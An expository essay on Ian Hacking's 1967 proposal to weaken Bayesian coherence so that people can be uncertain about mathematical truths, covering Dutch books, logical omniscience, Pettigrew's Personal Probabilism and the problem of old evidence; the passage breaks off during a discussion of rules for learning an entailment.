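# Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" and Bayesian uncertainty about logic and mathematics

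## Why Bayesian theory demands certainty about every logical truth

*Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, a 1967 paper by the philosopher Ian Hacking, addresses a gap in Bayesian theory, the standard mathematical account of how confident a rational person should be in a claim. The theory allows uncertainty about coin tosses, the weather and drug trials, but not about mathematics. Someone who has never worked out a distant digit of π, and so gives each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance, violates it. Hacking proposed weakening the theory's rules so that a person's probabilities need only be consistent with what that person knows. Philosophers of science later used this idea to explain how an old fact can come to support a new theory. In 2016 a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed the gap differently, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical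 statements before anyone has proved them.

### Probabilities as betting rates

A personal probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident a particular person is in a claim. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who arrived at the idea independently in the 1920s and 1930s, tied it to betting. A person's betting rate on a claim is the price they consider fair for a bet on it, divided by the amount the bet pays if the claim is true. A price is fair to them if they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet at that price. If I consider $6 a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, my betting rate on rain is 0.6.

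Personal probabilities must satisfy three axioms. Writing P(A) for the probability of A:

1. P(A) is never less than 0.
2. If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The conditional probability of a hypothesis h given evidence e is P(h and e) divided by P(e), provided P(e) is above 0. For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Conditionalization is the rule that, after learning e, a person's new probability for h should equal their old probability for h given e. Someone who learns that the die landed on an even number should then raise the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. The axioms do not include this rule, since they apply to a person's probabilities at a single moment. Hacking called the rule the "dynamic assumption".

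Ramsey and de Finetti argued that people should obey the axioms because anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person finds acceptable individually but that together are sure to lose that person money. Suppose a gambler has a betting rate of 0.4 on the die showing a six and only 0.3 on its showing an even number. A bookmaker can sell the gambler a ticket that pays $10 on a six for $4, and buy from the gambler a ticket that pays $10 on an even number for $3, which leaves the gambler $1 down before the roll.

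| Roll | Gambler collects on "six" | Gambler pays out on "even" | Gambler's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $10 | $10 | −$1 |
| 2 or 4 | $0 | $10 | −$11 |
| 1, 3 or 5 | $0 | $0 | −$1 |

The gambler could avoid a loss only if the die landed on a six that was not an even number, and the table has no row for that result because it is impossible. Betting rates that allow no Dutch book are called coherent, and they are exactly the rates that satisfy the axioms. The philosopher James Joyce's argument for the axioms uses accuracy instead of money. It holds that anyone whose probabilities break the axioms could have held others that were certain to be closer to the truth. Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020) treats these two arguments as the best available, and both depend on a prior decision about which possibilities to include in the table.

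### From coherence to logical omniscience

The second axiom requires certainty of every logical truth, however long or obscure. Together with the other axioms, it also requires a coherent person to be at least as confident in each consequence of a claim as in the claim itself. Suppose A entails B. Then A and not-B cannot both be true, so by the third axiom P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B). Since exactly one of B and not-B must be true, P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, and therefore P(A) ≤ P(B). Philosophers call the two requirements together logical omniscience.

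Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the ordinary principles of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent person must hold it as firmly as 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the person must give it probability 0. A probability of 10% is incoherent in either case. Little changes if the digits of π belong to arithmetic rather than to logic in the narrow sense, because anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of whatever follows from them.

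The corresponding Dutch book is strange. Suppose a person's betting rate on the claim is 0.1, so they will buy or sell for $1 a ticket that pays $10 if the claim is true. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who buys the ticket from this person is sure to make $9. If it is any other digit, a bookmaker who sells them the ticket is sure to make $1. One of the two transactions guarantees the person a loss, but neither they nor a bookmaker who has not calculated the digit knows which.

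Conditionalization cannot model learning a theorem, because conditionalizing on a theorem leaves a coherent person's probabilities unchanged. A theorem t has probability 1 from the start, so the probability of any h given t is P(h and t) divided by 1, which equals P(h).

The requirement of logical certainty mattered little in the first applications of Bayesian theory. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who weighs two hypotheses about a coin after twenty tosses. The possibilities are few and their logical relations are plain, so it is harmless to assume that the person sees them all. Pettigrew contrasts this with a first-year logic student who meets Peirce's law, the logical truth "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p". A student who has just learned truth tables may grow more confident of the formula as each of the four rows comes out true. This hardly seems irrational, though the axioms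 require the student to be certain before checking the first row.

### Savage's question

The British statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950 and, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, had proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited abilities. The difficulty reached a wider philosophical audience in May 1967, when the Western Division of the American Philosophical Association held a panel on personal probability in Chicago. The panel was opened by L. J. Savage, a Yale statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) had derived personal probabilities from axioms about a person's preferences among acts. Hacking and the philosopher Abner Shimony also contributed papers, and *Philosophy of Science* printed all three together that December. Shintaro Sono's commentary *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (2001) reproduces Savage's article paragraph by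 paragraph and mentions that Savage had gone through an early draft of Hacking's paper line by line.

Savage regarded the theory as normative, a tool for people to check their own decisions for incoherence. But he did not think that people should always obey it, and wrote that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". To comply fully, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than they could win. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved to allow for the cost of thinking. He was "inclined to believe" that this would lead to paradox "but unable to demonstrate" it. If the solution was instead to change how people use the theory, he wanted to know how they should use it.

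Savage did not spell out the paradox, but Sono suggests two forms it might take. In the first, working out whether a calculation is worth the effort itself takes effort, which one would have to estimate in turn, and so on without end. In the second, someone who insisted on an exact estimate of the effort might have to follow the calculation through step by step, and would then already have the answer when deciding not to look for it. Neither is a proof, since people make rough estimates of effort all the time and stop there. But the regress does threaten a theory in which every estimate must itself be ideally reasoned, which is the kind of theory Savage was defending.

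Savage considered the π example mild. A person composing a ten-word telegram chooses from a finite list and can discard most of it at once, but may still miss a wording that a friend would see immediately. As recently as 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that standard Bayesianism treats everything as instantly accessible, and that it is not obvious whether a more realistic model is possible.

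### Three ways of not knowing

Hacking took up Savage's question and found that it covered only one of three cases. In Savage's example, the person knows an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure sure to produce the digit, but doesn't use it because it would take too much effort.

Sometimes, though, a person knows of no algorithm, or has no access to one. Hacking's illustration was the question "does 777 occur in π?" Finding three sevens in a row among the digits answers the question, but a search that fails leaves it open, however long it has lasted. The example was out of date. According to entry *A050286* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, 777 first occurs at the 1,589th decimal place, where there are four sevens in a row. The computer ENIAC had calculated more than 2,000 places in 1949. The logical point still holds if one asks about a run of a hundred sevens instead.

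Hacking's remaining case is an undecidable class of questions, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer to every question in it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that questions about whether a given formula is a truth of first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", form such a class. A machine can list these truths without end, but no machine can determine, for every formula, whether it will ever appear on the list.

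Subtracting the cost of computation from the winnings would repair the theory for Savage's gambler, but it would not help someone who wonders about a hundred sevens, because that person has no calculation of known cost to pay for or decline. For that person, the theory would have to allow uncertainty and include some account of how uncertain to be.

### Is ignorance of logic a special kind of ignorance?

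A defender of the standard theory can answer that mathematical ignorance is a failure of reasoning, whereas ignorance of the weather is only a lack of information. To illustrate the distinction, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss that we did not see, no amount of thought will reveal it. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, we could find the output by thought alone. Uncertainty that reasoning or calculation could remove without any new observation is called logical uncertainty.

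Hacking refused to build the distinction into the theory of probability, and pointed to how people actually find things out. In the nineteenth century the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau dipped wire frames into soapy water. The film across a frame settles into a surface with less area than any close neighbour, so looking at it could answer a question in geometry that mathematicians could not yet answer by proof. A programmer using a Monte Carlo method does something similar with random numbers. To estimate π, for instance, the programmer can scatter points at random over a square and count the share that falls inside the largest circle the square will hold, which should be close to π/4. Mathematics alone fixes the value of π, yet the programmer learns about it from a sample and reports a margin of error, as a pollster would. Both cases show that observation can provide evidence about a mathematical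 question. They do not show that the two sorts of uncertainty are the same, since the geometer and the programmer could in principle have reached the answer by reasoning.

Hacking compared two beginners. One is new to binary arithmetic and has to multiply two numbers written in 0s and 1s. The other is new to London and has to find a way across the city on the Underground. Each question has a definite answer that other people could give at once. Each beginner can guess, ask, or learn the system, and the sensible choice depends on how much the answer is worth. The standard theory allows the traveller to be unsure of the route but treats the arithmetician's doubt as incoherent. Hacking saw no ground for this difference when someone is deciding what to do next. I think he was right about decisions, but it is less clear that his argument settles how we should assess the two people's reasoning,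 which is the question defenders of logical omniscience focus on.

### Omniscience as an ideal

According to *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, a very popular view among Bayesians is that the requirement to be certain of every logical truth is correct for an ideally rational person. Smithies (2015) defends this view in full in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. The philosopher Richard Foley raises the main objection, which is that if knowing all of logic is an ideal we can approach, so is knowing every fact about the world, and no one thinks that rationality requires the latter.

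Smithies replies that ignorance of logic spoils reasoning in a way that ignorance of fact does not, and borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. Kelly can see a grizzly cub close by and knows that being near one is dangerous, but fails to put the two facts together. Cherry also knows that being near a cub is dangerous, but doesn't know where Kelly is. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that someone free of every lapse like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, but would not thereby know every fact. Smithies explains this difference by what justifies each kind of belief. Experience justifies beliefs about the world, and it can mislead a rational person. A logical truth, on this account, itself justifies believing it, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

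Smithies is not troubled that no human being could meet the standard. People with Capgras delusion cannot help believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, and we still call the belief irrational. An ideal of chess or scientific understanding may also be beyond everyone's reach.

Smithies also accepts that ordinary standards of rationality differ from ideal ones. If I have checked a proof several times and it is correct, then by ideal standards I should bet my house against a nickel on it. By ordinary standards I should refuse. If my house is worth $300,000, the bet is worth taking only if the chance of an error is below about one in six million, and nobody who knows how often people make mistakes in proofs should be that sure. Smithies even says that someone who faces fifty theorems and fifty refutable formulas, all too complicated to tell apart, should give each of them a probability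 of 0.5.

This concession considerably narrows the dispute between Smithies and Hacking. They can agree about what Savage's gambler should do, but they disagree about whether the probability axioms describe an ideal of rationality that the gambler falls short of or misdescribe rationality itself. Mattias Skipper challenges the ideal in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, arguing that logical omniscience can conflict with the duty to proportion belief to evidence. If a flawless logician received strong but misleading evidence that a drug had corrupted her reasoning, it would be dogmatic of her to remain certain of every theorem, even though she would be right about them all.

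Smithies's ideal also gives little practical guidance. It assigns 1 to each of the fifty theorems and 0 to each of the fifty refutable formulas, but the person with the list needs to know how a set of 0.5s should fit together, and what should happen to the rest when one of the hundred formulas turns out to be a theorem. Hacking tries to answer the first question with replacement axioms that refer to what a person does not know to be false. The bear cub example raises a difficulty for these axioms too, because they excuse the gambler who has not computed a digit but must still leave some ground for criticising Kelly.

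## Hacking's axioms, based on what a person does not know to be false

Hacking still measured confidence by betting rates. But a ticket on a digit of π cannot pay out until someone has worked out the digit, so he considered bets that the two sides settle only when they find out the answer. If they never find out, neither side pays. People can then bet on whether a hundred sevens in a row occur in π, even though no known procedure is sure to find the answer.

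This arrangement distorts betting rates when one answer is easier to establish than the other. The following example is mine, not Hacking's. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will find a counterexample to a conjecture, and a 0.5% chance that someone will prove that none exists. Otherwise the question will stay open forever. Consider a ticket that costs $8 and pays $10 if there is a counterexample. The buyer has a 2% chance of gaining $2 and a 0.5% chance of losing $8. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 4 cents, so $8 is the fair price and the betting rate is 0.8. The rate is still 0.8 even if the mathematician thinks there is only a 10% chance that a counterexample exists.

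The reason is that the mathematician expects a counterexample, if there is one, to be found with a chance of one in five, but expects the conjecture, if true, to be proved with a chance of only about one in 180. The betting rate measures how likely a counterexample is given that the question gets an answer. It matches the mathematician's confidence only when both answers would be equally easy to establish if correct. Savage's digit of π meets this condition, because the same calculation would reveal any digit. The hundred sevens are far from meeting it if the only method is to search, because a search can never establish that the answer is no. Nobody could then lose money by paying $9.99 for a $10 ticket on yes. An imaginary referee who was sure to announce the truth would remove the distortion, but the change was meant to let people settle their bets by finding things out for themselves,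 and with a referee they could not.

### Sentences and personal possibility

Hacking attached probabilities to sentences, not to propositions. On one common account, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Every theorem of arithmetic then expresses the same proposition, the one true in all possible worlds, so nobody could doubt one theorem while being sure of another. But a person can understand two sentences without seeing that they are equivalent. Each person in Hacking's theory therefore has a personal language, which consists of the sentences to which that person assigns probabilities.

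In Hacking's sense, a sentence is possible for a person if that person does not know that it is false. For someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π, "the digit is a 7" is possible, and so are the sentences naming the other nine digits, although nine of the ten contradict arithmetic. Personal possibility changes with time, since a sentence stops being possible for a person who discovers that it is false.

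How much this permits depends on what counts as knowing. In a generous sense, people know whatever follows from what they know, so anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic already knows the digit. Hacking used the stricter sense of an examiner, who gives no marks for a theorem to a candidate who can only recite the Euclidean axioms it follows from. In this sense, someone can know p and "if p then q" and still not know q, because they have never put the two together.

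### The revised axioms

With personal possibility in place of logical possibility, the axioms that mention logic become:

1. If not-p is not possible for the person, then P(p) = 1.
2. If "p and q" is not possible for the person, then P(p or q) = P(p) + P(q).

The rule against negative probabilities is unchanged. People must therefore be certain of whatever they know, and must add the probabilities of two sentences when they know the two are not both true. The gambler who has not calculated the digit may now give it a 10% chance of being a 7.

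Neither axiom distinguishes logical knowledge from any other kind. *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, by Sinan Dogramaci, gives the example of a detective who knows that the butler or the maid, but not both, committed a murder. The detective's probabilities for the two suspects should add up to 1, even though logic alone does not exclude a conspiracy. This fits Hacking's view that the traveller on the Underground and the beginner at binary arithmetic are in the same position.

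The axioms also give some ground for criticising Kelly, who fails to see that she is in danger from the bear. Let p be "Kelly is near a grizzly cub" and q be "Kelly is in danger". Suppose she knows p, and knows that "p and not-q" is false. The first axiom gives P(p) = 1, and the second gives P(p or not-q) = 1 + P(not-q). Since no probability exceeds 1, P(not-q) must be 0. Kelly must therefore give zero probability to being safe, although in the examiner's sense she does not yet know that she is in danger.

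This result is welcome in the bear example but less so for proofs, because the same reasoning carries certainty along a chain of any length. Suppose the steps of a two-hundred-line proof are written on separate cards, in the form "it is false that line 1 holds and line 2 does not", and the cards are shuffled. Someone who knows line 1 and what is on every card, but has never put the cards in order, must still be certain of line 200. Savage's gambler avoids this requirement only because they have not done the calculation and so do not know its separate steps either. The revised axioms therefore require more certainty than the examiner's sense of knowledge would suggest.

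Stronger assumptions about what people know yield stronger theories. Hacking listed six, starting from his definition of personal possibility and ending with what he called "God's theory", which suits a being that knows every logical truth. He also placed on the list the proposal in Vickers's *Some Remarks on Coherence and Subjective Probability* (1965), which treats the probability calculus as a logic of partial belief. A single extra assumption can make a great difference, such as the assumption that anyone who knows p and "if p then q" also knows q. Some standard systems for the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" use this step as their only rule of inference, so a person who knew all the axioms of such a system would at once know every logical truth of that kind, including Peirce's law.

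### Changing one's probabilities

Hacking noticed that the ordinary Dutch book argument does not support the dynamic assumption that people learn by conditionalization. In *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Howson (1993) credits him as the first to notice this.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to "h and e" and 0.3 to "not-h and e". The probability of e is then 0.6, so the probability of h given e is 0.3 divided by 0.6, or 0.5. On learning e, this person changes the probability of h to 0.625 instead of 0.5. The old probabilities satisfied the axioms, and so do the new ones, with 0.625 for h and 0.375 for not-h. A bookmaker who had bought a ticket on h at the old rate could sell it back at a profit. But without warning of the change, the bookmaker would have had no reason to buy a ticket rather than sell one, and could just as well have sold one and lost money.

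David Lewis later found a way to exploit a person who plans such a change, and Paul Teller published the argument in 1973. Suppose the person has announced the move to 0.625 in advance. The bookmaker can then propose these transactions, each of them fair by the person's own rates at the time:

| Transaction | Person's balance if e is false | Person's balance if e is true |
|---|---|---|
| Person sells for $20 a ticket that pays $40 if h, with a refund if e is false | $0 | +$20 |
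| Person buys for $3 a ticket that pays $5 if e | −$3 | +$2 |
| After learning e, person buys back the ticket on h for $25 | no transaction | −$25 |
| Total | −$3 | −$3 |

The person loses $3 regardless of whether e or h is true. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, following Bas van Fraassen, explains that the scheme needs a commitment made in advance. It shows at most that one should not adopt a rule for changing one's mind that conflicts with conditionalization. It does not apply to someone who has no such rule and simply arrives at 0.625 when the time comes.

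Howson doubts that even the planner is inconsistent, since the bookmaker combines rates that the planner holds at different times. A person who believes something today and its opposite tomorrow has changed their mind rather than contradicted themselves. Howson imagines someone who is certain of A but suspects that a brain lesion is about to make them doubt it. Let B be the claim that tomorrow they will give A a probability of one half. Today their probability for A given B is 1, because they are certain of A whatever happens to their brain. Yet if B is true, their probability for A tomorrow will be one half, which breaks the rule. They can foresee this without being incoherent.

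Howson still thinks conditionalization correctly describes an ideal reasoner who learns something that is not about their own beliefs. Ordinary people may depart from it for a better reason than brain damage, because new information can make them notice consequences they had overlooked. Hacking's theory is about such people. Someone might move to 0.625 because learning e made them notice a consequence of h for the first time.

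### What the bookmaker may know

Hacking changed the definition of coherence to suit his axioms. Under the new definition, a person is incoherent only if someone who knows no more than that person can be sure of winning against them. A bookmaker who wins by secretly calculating a digit of π therefore no longer shows that the gambler is incoherent. Lewis's planner still seems to be incoherent, since the planner knows about the plan, just as the bookmaker does.

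The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against tying coherence to what the bookmaker knows. If a Dutch book matters because it reveals an inconsistency, it is enough that the bets exist. A person's beliefs can be inconsistent even if neither that person nor the bookmaker has noticed. This seems right about inconsistency, but the entry also allows that someone who has missed a complicated logical truth may not be unreasonable. Hacking's definition is better suited to judging the person than to judging the set of beliefs.

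The entry also gives a good reason to want a definition like Hacking's. Suppose a person knows that a formula is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which, and has to name a betting rate. A rate of 0.5 is certain to allow a Dutch book in the ordinary sense, while a wild guess of 0 or 1 might avoid one by being correct. Someone whose only aim was to be coherent in that sense would do better to guess than to report their uncertainty. On Hacking's definition, 0.5 is coherent because a bookmaker who also has no idea whether the formula is true cannot tell which side of the bet to take.

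As in the standard theory, betting rates are supposed to be coherent in Hacking's sense exactly when they satisfy his axioms. He stated this as a theorem but gave no proof. One difficulty is the way he settles bets. Suppose a gambler knows that A and B are not both true, and has betting rates of 0.3 on A, 0.3 on B and 0.7 on "A or B", which breaks the second axiom. A bookmaker can buy $10 tickets on A and on B from the gambler for $3 each, and sell the gambler a $10 ticket on "A or B" for $7. If the truth about both sentences becomes known, the gambler loses $1. But if someone disproves A and nobody ever finds out about B, the gambler keeps the $3 for the ticket on A, the other two tickets are refunded, and the gambler gains $3. For the bookmaker to be sure of winning, the two sides would have to agree not to settle any of the tickets until they can settle them all.

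### From possible sentences to possible worlds

Pettigrew rebuilds the theory around possible worlds, which allows the use of existing mathematical theorems. The Dutch book argument and Joyce's accuracy argument both need a list of such worlds. Pettigrew concludes that the list should contain every world the person has not yet ruled out, by observation, reasoning or any other means, including some that are logically impossible. If the list contained only the actual world, every losing bet would be irrational. Limiting it to worlds that are possible given the facts about who is who would also be too strict, because someone who does not know that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man can reasonably bet as if they were two, even though no such world is possible.

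The resulting requirement, Personal Probabilism, is that a person's probabilities be a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Pettigrew illustrates this with three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". At first the person has not noticed what C is, so they have not ruled out any of the eight combinations of truth values for the three sentences.

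| What the person has learned | Worlds left, with the truth values of A, B and C in that order | What Personal Probabilism requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | TTT, TTF, TFT, TFF, FTT, FTF, FFT, FFF | Only that each probability lies between 0 and 1 |
| C is "A or B" | TTT, TFT, FTT, FFF | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| A and B are not both true | TFT, FTT, FFF | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

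At the first stage the person may be more confident of A than of C, even though A entails C. At the second stage the person may assign probabilities of 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to C. These result from averaging over the four remaining worlds with weights of 2/12, 1/12, 6/12 and 3/12, in the order of the table. At the third stage these probabilities are no longer allowed, because those of A and B add up to 11/12, not 3/4. They would still be allowed if the person understood C but had never learned that A and B exclude each other.

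Hacking considers sentences one at a time and asks whether the person knows each to be false. A possible world in this sense instead gives a truth value to every sentence the person has an opinion about. This helps to represent learning what a sentence means. If the person discovers that C is the disjunction of A and B, they rule out four worlds, but they do not become certain of A, B or C, because none of these sentences states what they discovered. Pettigrew also avoids relying on the notion of knowledge, which some philosophers distrust, by asking only which worlds a person's thinking and experience have excluded.

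The drawback of using worlds is that it combines pieces of knowledge that the person may have kept apart. Suppose a gambler knows, for each pair among three horses, that the two cannot both win, but has never considered all three together. As long as the gambler has not noticed that "one of the first two wins, and so does the third" is false, Hacking's axioms allow a probability of 0.5 for each horse. Personal Probabilism forbids this, because at most one of the horses wins in every world that the gambler has not ruled out, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A bookmaker who charges the gambler $5 for a ticket on each horse, which pays $10 if that horse wins, takes in $15 and pays out at most $10. On Hacking's definition, whether this bookmaker is assured of winning depends on whether someone who knows no more than the gambler must also have failed to combine the three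 facts.

### Do these norms require anything?

A theory that excuses people for whatever they have failed to notice may end up excusing every mistake. Dogramaci raises this objection to a related theory by the philosopher Robbie Williams, which is based on what might be true as far as a given person is concerned. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of one half, snow one half, and "rain or snow" three quarters. This looks like a mistake if the person thinks it cannot both rain and snow. But we can always say that the person thinks it might do both, which makes the probabilities consistent. If we can explain away every apparent violation by adding another possibility, the theory places no constraint on anyone's probabilities.

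Dogramaci exempts Hacking from the charge, because what people know is not up to them in the way that what might be true for them seems to be. But knowing something involves believing it, so a stubborn person could still escape Hacking's axioms by refusing to believe what the evidence plainly shows. To prevent this, Dogramaci replaces what people know with what they are in a position to know, which includes the simple consequences of what they know but not a remote theorem that they cannot prove. The amended requirements apply only to sentences that people have considered or ought to have considered. Kelly should have considered whether she was in danger, but nobody needs to consider every disjunction that follows from what they know.

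Pettigrew takes the charge to threaten Personal Probabilism too, and replies that it rests on a fallacy. Even if there is no single sentence that everyone must be certain of, everyone may still have to be certain of some sentence or other. Pettigrew has taught logic many times, and has repeatedly proved that "if p then q" entails "if not q then not p". Having ruled out every world in which this fails, Pettigrew must be certain of it. A person can still break this requirement, because excluding worlds and setting confidence are separate processes, and the second could go wrong and leave the person's confidence at 0.5. This answers Dogramaci only if there is some fact about which worlds a person has excluded, apart from how confident the person is. Pettigrew suggests that a person excludes a world by using a reliable method of thinking or observing, but leaves the details open.

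Pettigrew also considers a "revenge" objection, on which the old problem returns in a new form. Personal Probabilism requires a person to be certain of whatever is true in every world they have not ruled out. If people can overlook that a sentence is true in every logically possible world, perhaps they can also overlook that it is true in every world still open to them. Pettigrew answers that they cannot, because a sentence is true in all those worlds only when the person's own thinking has ruled out every world in which it is false, and this "cannot happen without you realising it".

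I do not think this is right. Consider someone who has just read the clues of a sudoku and knows the rules. Every wrong way of filling in the grid breaks a rule or contradicts a clue, so by learning the rules and the clues this person has excluded every grid except the solution. Personal Probabilism then requires certainty about every square before the person has started solving the puzzle. Pettigrew could reply that people do not exclude a grid until they have considered it and seen what is wrong with it. But in the example of A, B and C, the person excludes four worlds at once just by learning what C means, without inspecting each one. The shuffled cards raise the same problem for Hacking's axioms, even though those axioms do not combine everything that a person knows, as the three horses show.

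Hacking still considered the classical axioms a good model and did not ask statisticians to give them up. The more logic a person knows, the more of the classical rules the revised axioms require that person to follow. Someone who knows that a sentence is a logical truth must give it a probability of 1. Someone who recognises "A or B" as the disjunction of A and B, and "A and B" as their conjunction, must set P(A or B) equal to P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). A person comparing two hypotheses about a coin can see all the logical relations that matter, so the classical and revised axioms require the same probabilities.

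## Learning a logical truth: when to reason, and how belief changes

Hacking's axioms require more of people who know more logic, so a person who never works anything out has the fewest requirements to meet. Pettigrew discusses the worry that such a theory makes "logical sloth" acceptable. Hacking's answer was to treat reasoning as an action that uses resources and that people choose in the hope of a benefit. People who refuse to reason may then be choosing badly, judged by their own probabilities.

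### What a calculation is worth

The answer relies on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose a person must choose among several options and can first get some free information. They will conditionalize on whatever they learn, then choose the option with the highest expected value. Good proved that they cannot expect to do worse by getting the information, and that they expect to do better if there is some chance it will change their choice. Whatever they learn, the option they then choose will have at least as high an expected value, by their new probabilities, as the one they would have chosen without the information. Since this holds for everything they might learn, it also holds on average.

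A calculation can have this kind of value under Hacking's axioms, but never in the standard theory, because there a coherent person is already certain of the result. In Hacking's example, a person may name one of three possible answers to a problem and wins a prize if the answer is right. The size of the prize depends on the answer.

| Answer | Person's probability | Prize if correct | Expected winnings from a guess |
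|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | $4 | $0.80 |
| Second | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |
| Third | 0.4 | $2 | $0.80 |

A guess is worth 80 cents whichever answer the person names. Someone who calculates first will always name the right answer, and can therefore expect 0.2 × $4 + 0.4 × $2 + 0.4 × $2, or $2.40, which is $1.60 more than a guess. If each step costs 25 cents, six steps cost $1.50 and seven cost $1.75, so the person should calculate if the answer is at most six steps away, and otherwise guess.

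Good's theorem assumes conditionalization, and Hacking noticed that the ordinary Dutch book argument does not support that rule. His example assumes much less, only that the person will name whatever answer the calculation produces. Conditionalization matters more when a calculation yields only a hint, because the hint's value depends on how the person would respond to it.

A more serious difficulty is that the comparison itself takes thought. Working out the $2.40 requires three multiplications and two additions. If these also cost 25 cents each, they use up $1.25 of the $1.60 before the person has started working towards the answer, and it might have been better to guess at once. Finding out whether it would have been better takes more arithmetic, which also costs money. This is the regress that Sono suspected behind Savage's talk of paradox.

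Under Hacking's theory, a person can stop deliberating at any level of reflection and act on the rough probabilities they have now. Their confidence that a problem would take more than six steps is a personal probability, and the axioms do not require them to have calculated it. But the theory does not specify the level at which they should stop. It gives grounds for criticising someone who guesses despite thinking that calculating would be worthwhile, but fewer grounds for criticising the person the objection was about, who is too lazy to consider whether to calculate.

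Pettigrew's version also applies to the lazy person. It obliges people to reason whenever the expected gain outweighs the effort, whether or not they have compared the two. If a person's probabilities for sentences fit several assignments of probability to possible worlds, reasoning is obligatory only if it is worthwhile under all of them. Pettigrew also proves a counterpart of Good's theorem for accuracy, which shows that learning can be worthwhile even if no bet depends on it. How much effort a gain in accuracy justifies depends on how much the person values accuracy compared with other things.

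On this account, a logic teacher who doubts one of De Morgan's laws is irrational, because the teacher could check it with almost no effort. A first-year student with the same doubt may not be irrational, since the check would take the student far more effort. Pettigrew therefore doesn't have to say in general which contradictions are obvious and which are subtle. The account also explains what is wrong with Kelly's reasoning about the bear, since she could put two facts together with almost no effort and doing so might save her life.

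Pettigrew then considers a reasoner who can learn logical truths without effort. Such a reasoner should be logically omniscient, but it need not know every fact about the world, because observation still takes effort. This supports Smithies's conclusion about ideal rationality, but for a different reason. Logic differs from observation here only in the effort it takes, and a being that could observe everything without effort would have to know all the facts too. The result therefore fits Hacking's comparison between the beginner at binary arithmetic and the traveller on the Underground. Pettigrew's ideal reasoner must also be able to acquire logical knowledge immediately. Questions about first-order logic are undecidable, so a reasoner that worked through effortless steps one after another could search forever without an answer.

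### The problem of old evidence

When someone finishes a piece of reasoning, their other probabilities may have to change. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour described a case from science in which the standard theory cannot explain such a change. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves slightly further than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein showed in 1915 that his new theory of gravitation accounted for it. Physicists took the result as strong support for his theory.

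Let h be Einstein's theory and e the fact about Mercury. Because everyone already knew e, P(e) = 1. Then P(h and e) = P(h), so the probability of h given e is P(h) divided by 1, and conditionalizing on e leaves the probability of h unchanged. Glymour concluded that in Bayesian theory a known fact can never support a new theory.

Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), separates two puzzles in this argument. People today still count Mercury's orbit as evidence for Einstein's theory, although thinking about it no longer makes them more confident. Garber suggests that it counts as evidence because learning of it would have raised their confidence if they had not already known it. Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), objects that it is often unclear what someone would have believed without a given piece of knowledge. For example,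 that knowledge might once have saved their life, so without it they would be dead and have no beliefs.

Eells prefers to say that e is evidence for h, for a particular person, if learning e once raised that person's confidence in h. Oddly, this means that whether e is evidence for h can depend on the order in which the person learns things. Suppose their confidence in h starts at 0.5, and would be 0.7 given e alone, 0.9 given another fact f alone, and 0.8 given both. If they learn e first, their confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and e counts in favour of h, but if they learn f first, learning e lowers their confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 and e counts against h.

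The harder puzzle is why Einstein's own confidence rose in 1915. Garber's explanation is that Einstein already knew e, and learned then that h entails e. If he had designed h to fit Mercury's orbit and had known from the start that it did, the fit would have given him no further reason to believe it. Standard Bayesian theory can't describe what Einstein learned, because it assumes that people already know everything a theory entails. Philosophers had usually treated this assumption, called logical omniscience, as a harmless simplification in a theory about learning from experience. Garber's explanation implies that it distorts the account of that kind of learning too.

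### Two ways to learn an entailment

Garber considers two rules for someone who has just learned that h entails e. The first comes from Good, who called it "evolving probability". The person sets the probability of e given h to 1, then adjusts their other probabilities to make them all coherent, or as nearly coherent as they can. The second rule is ordinary conditionalization on the sentence "h entails e".

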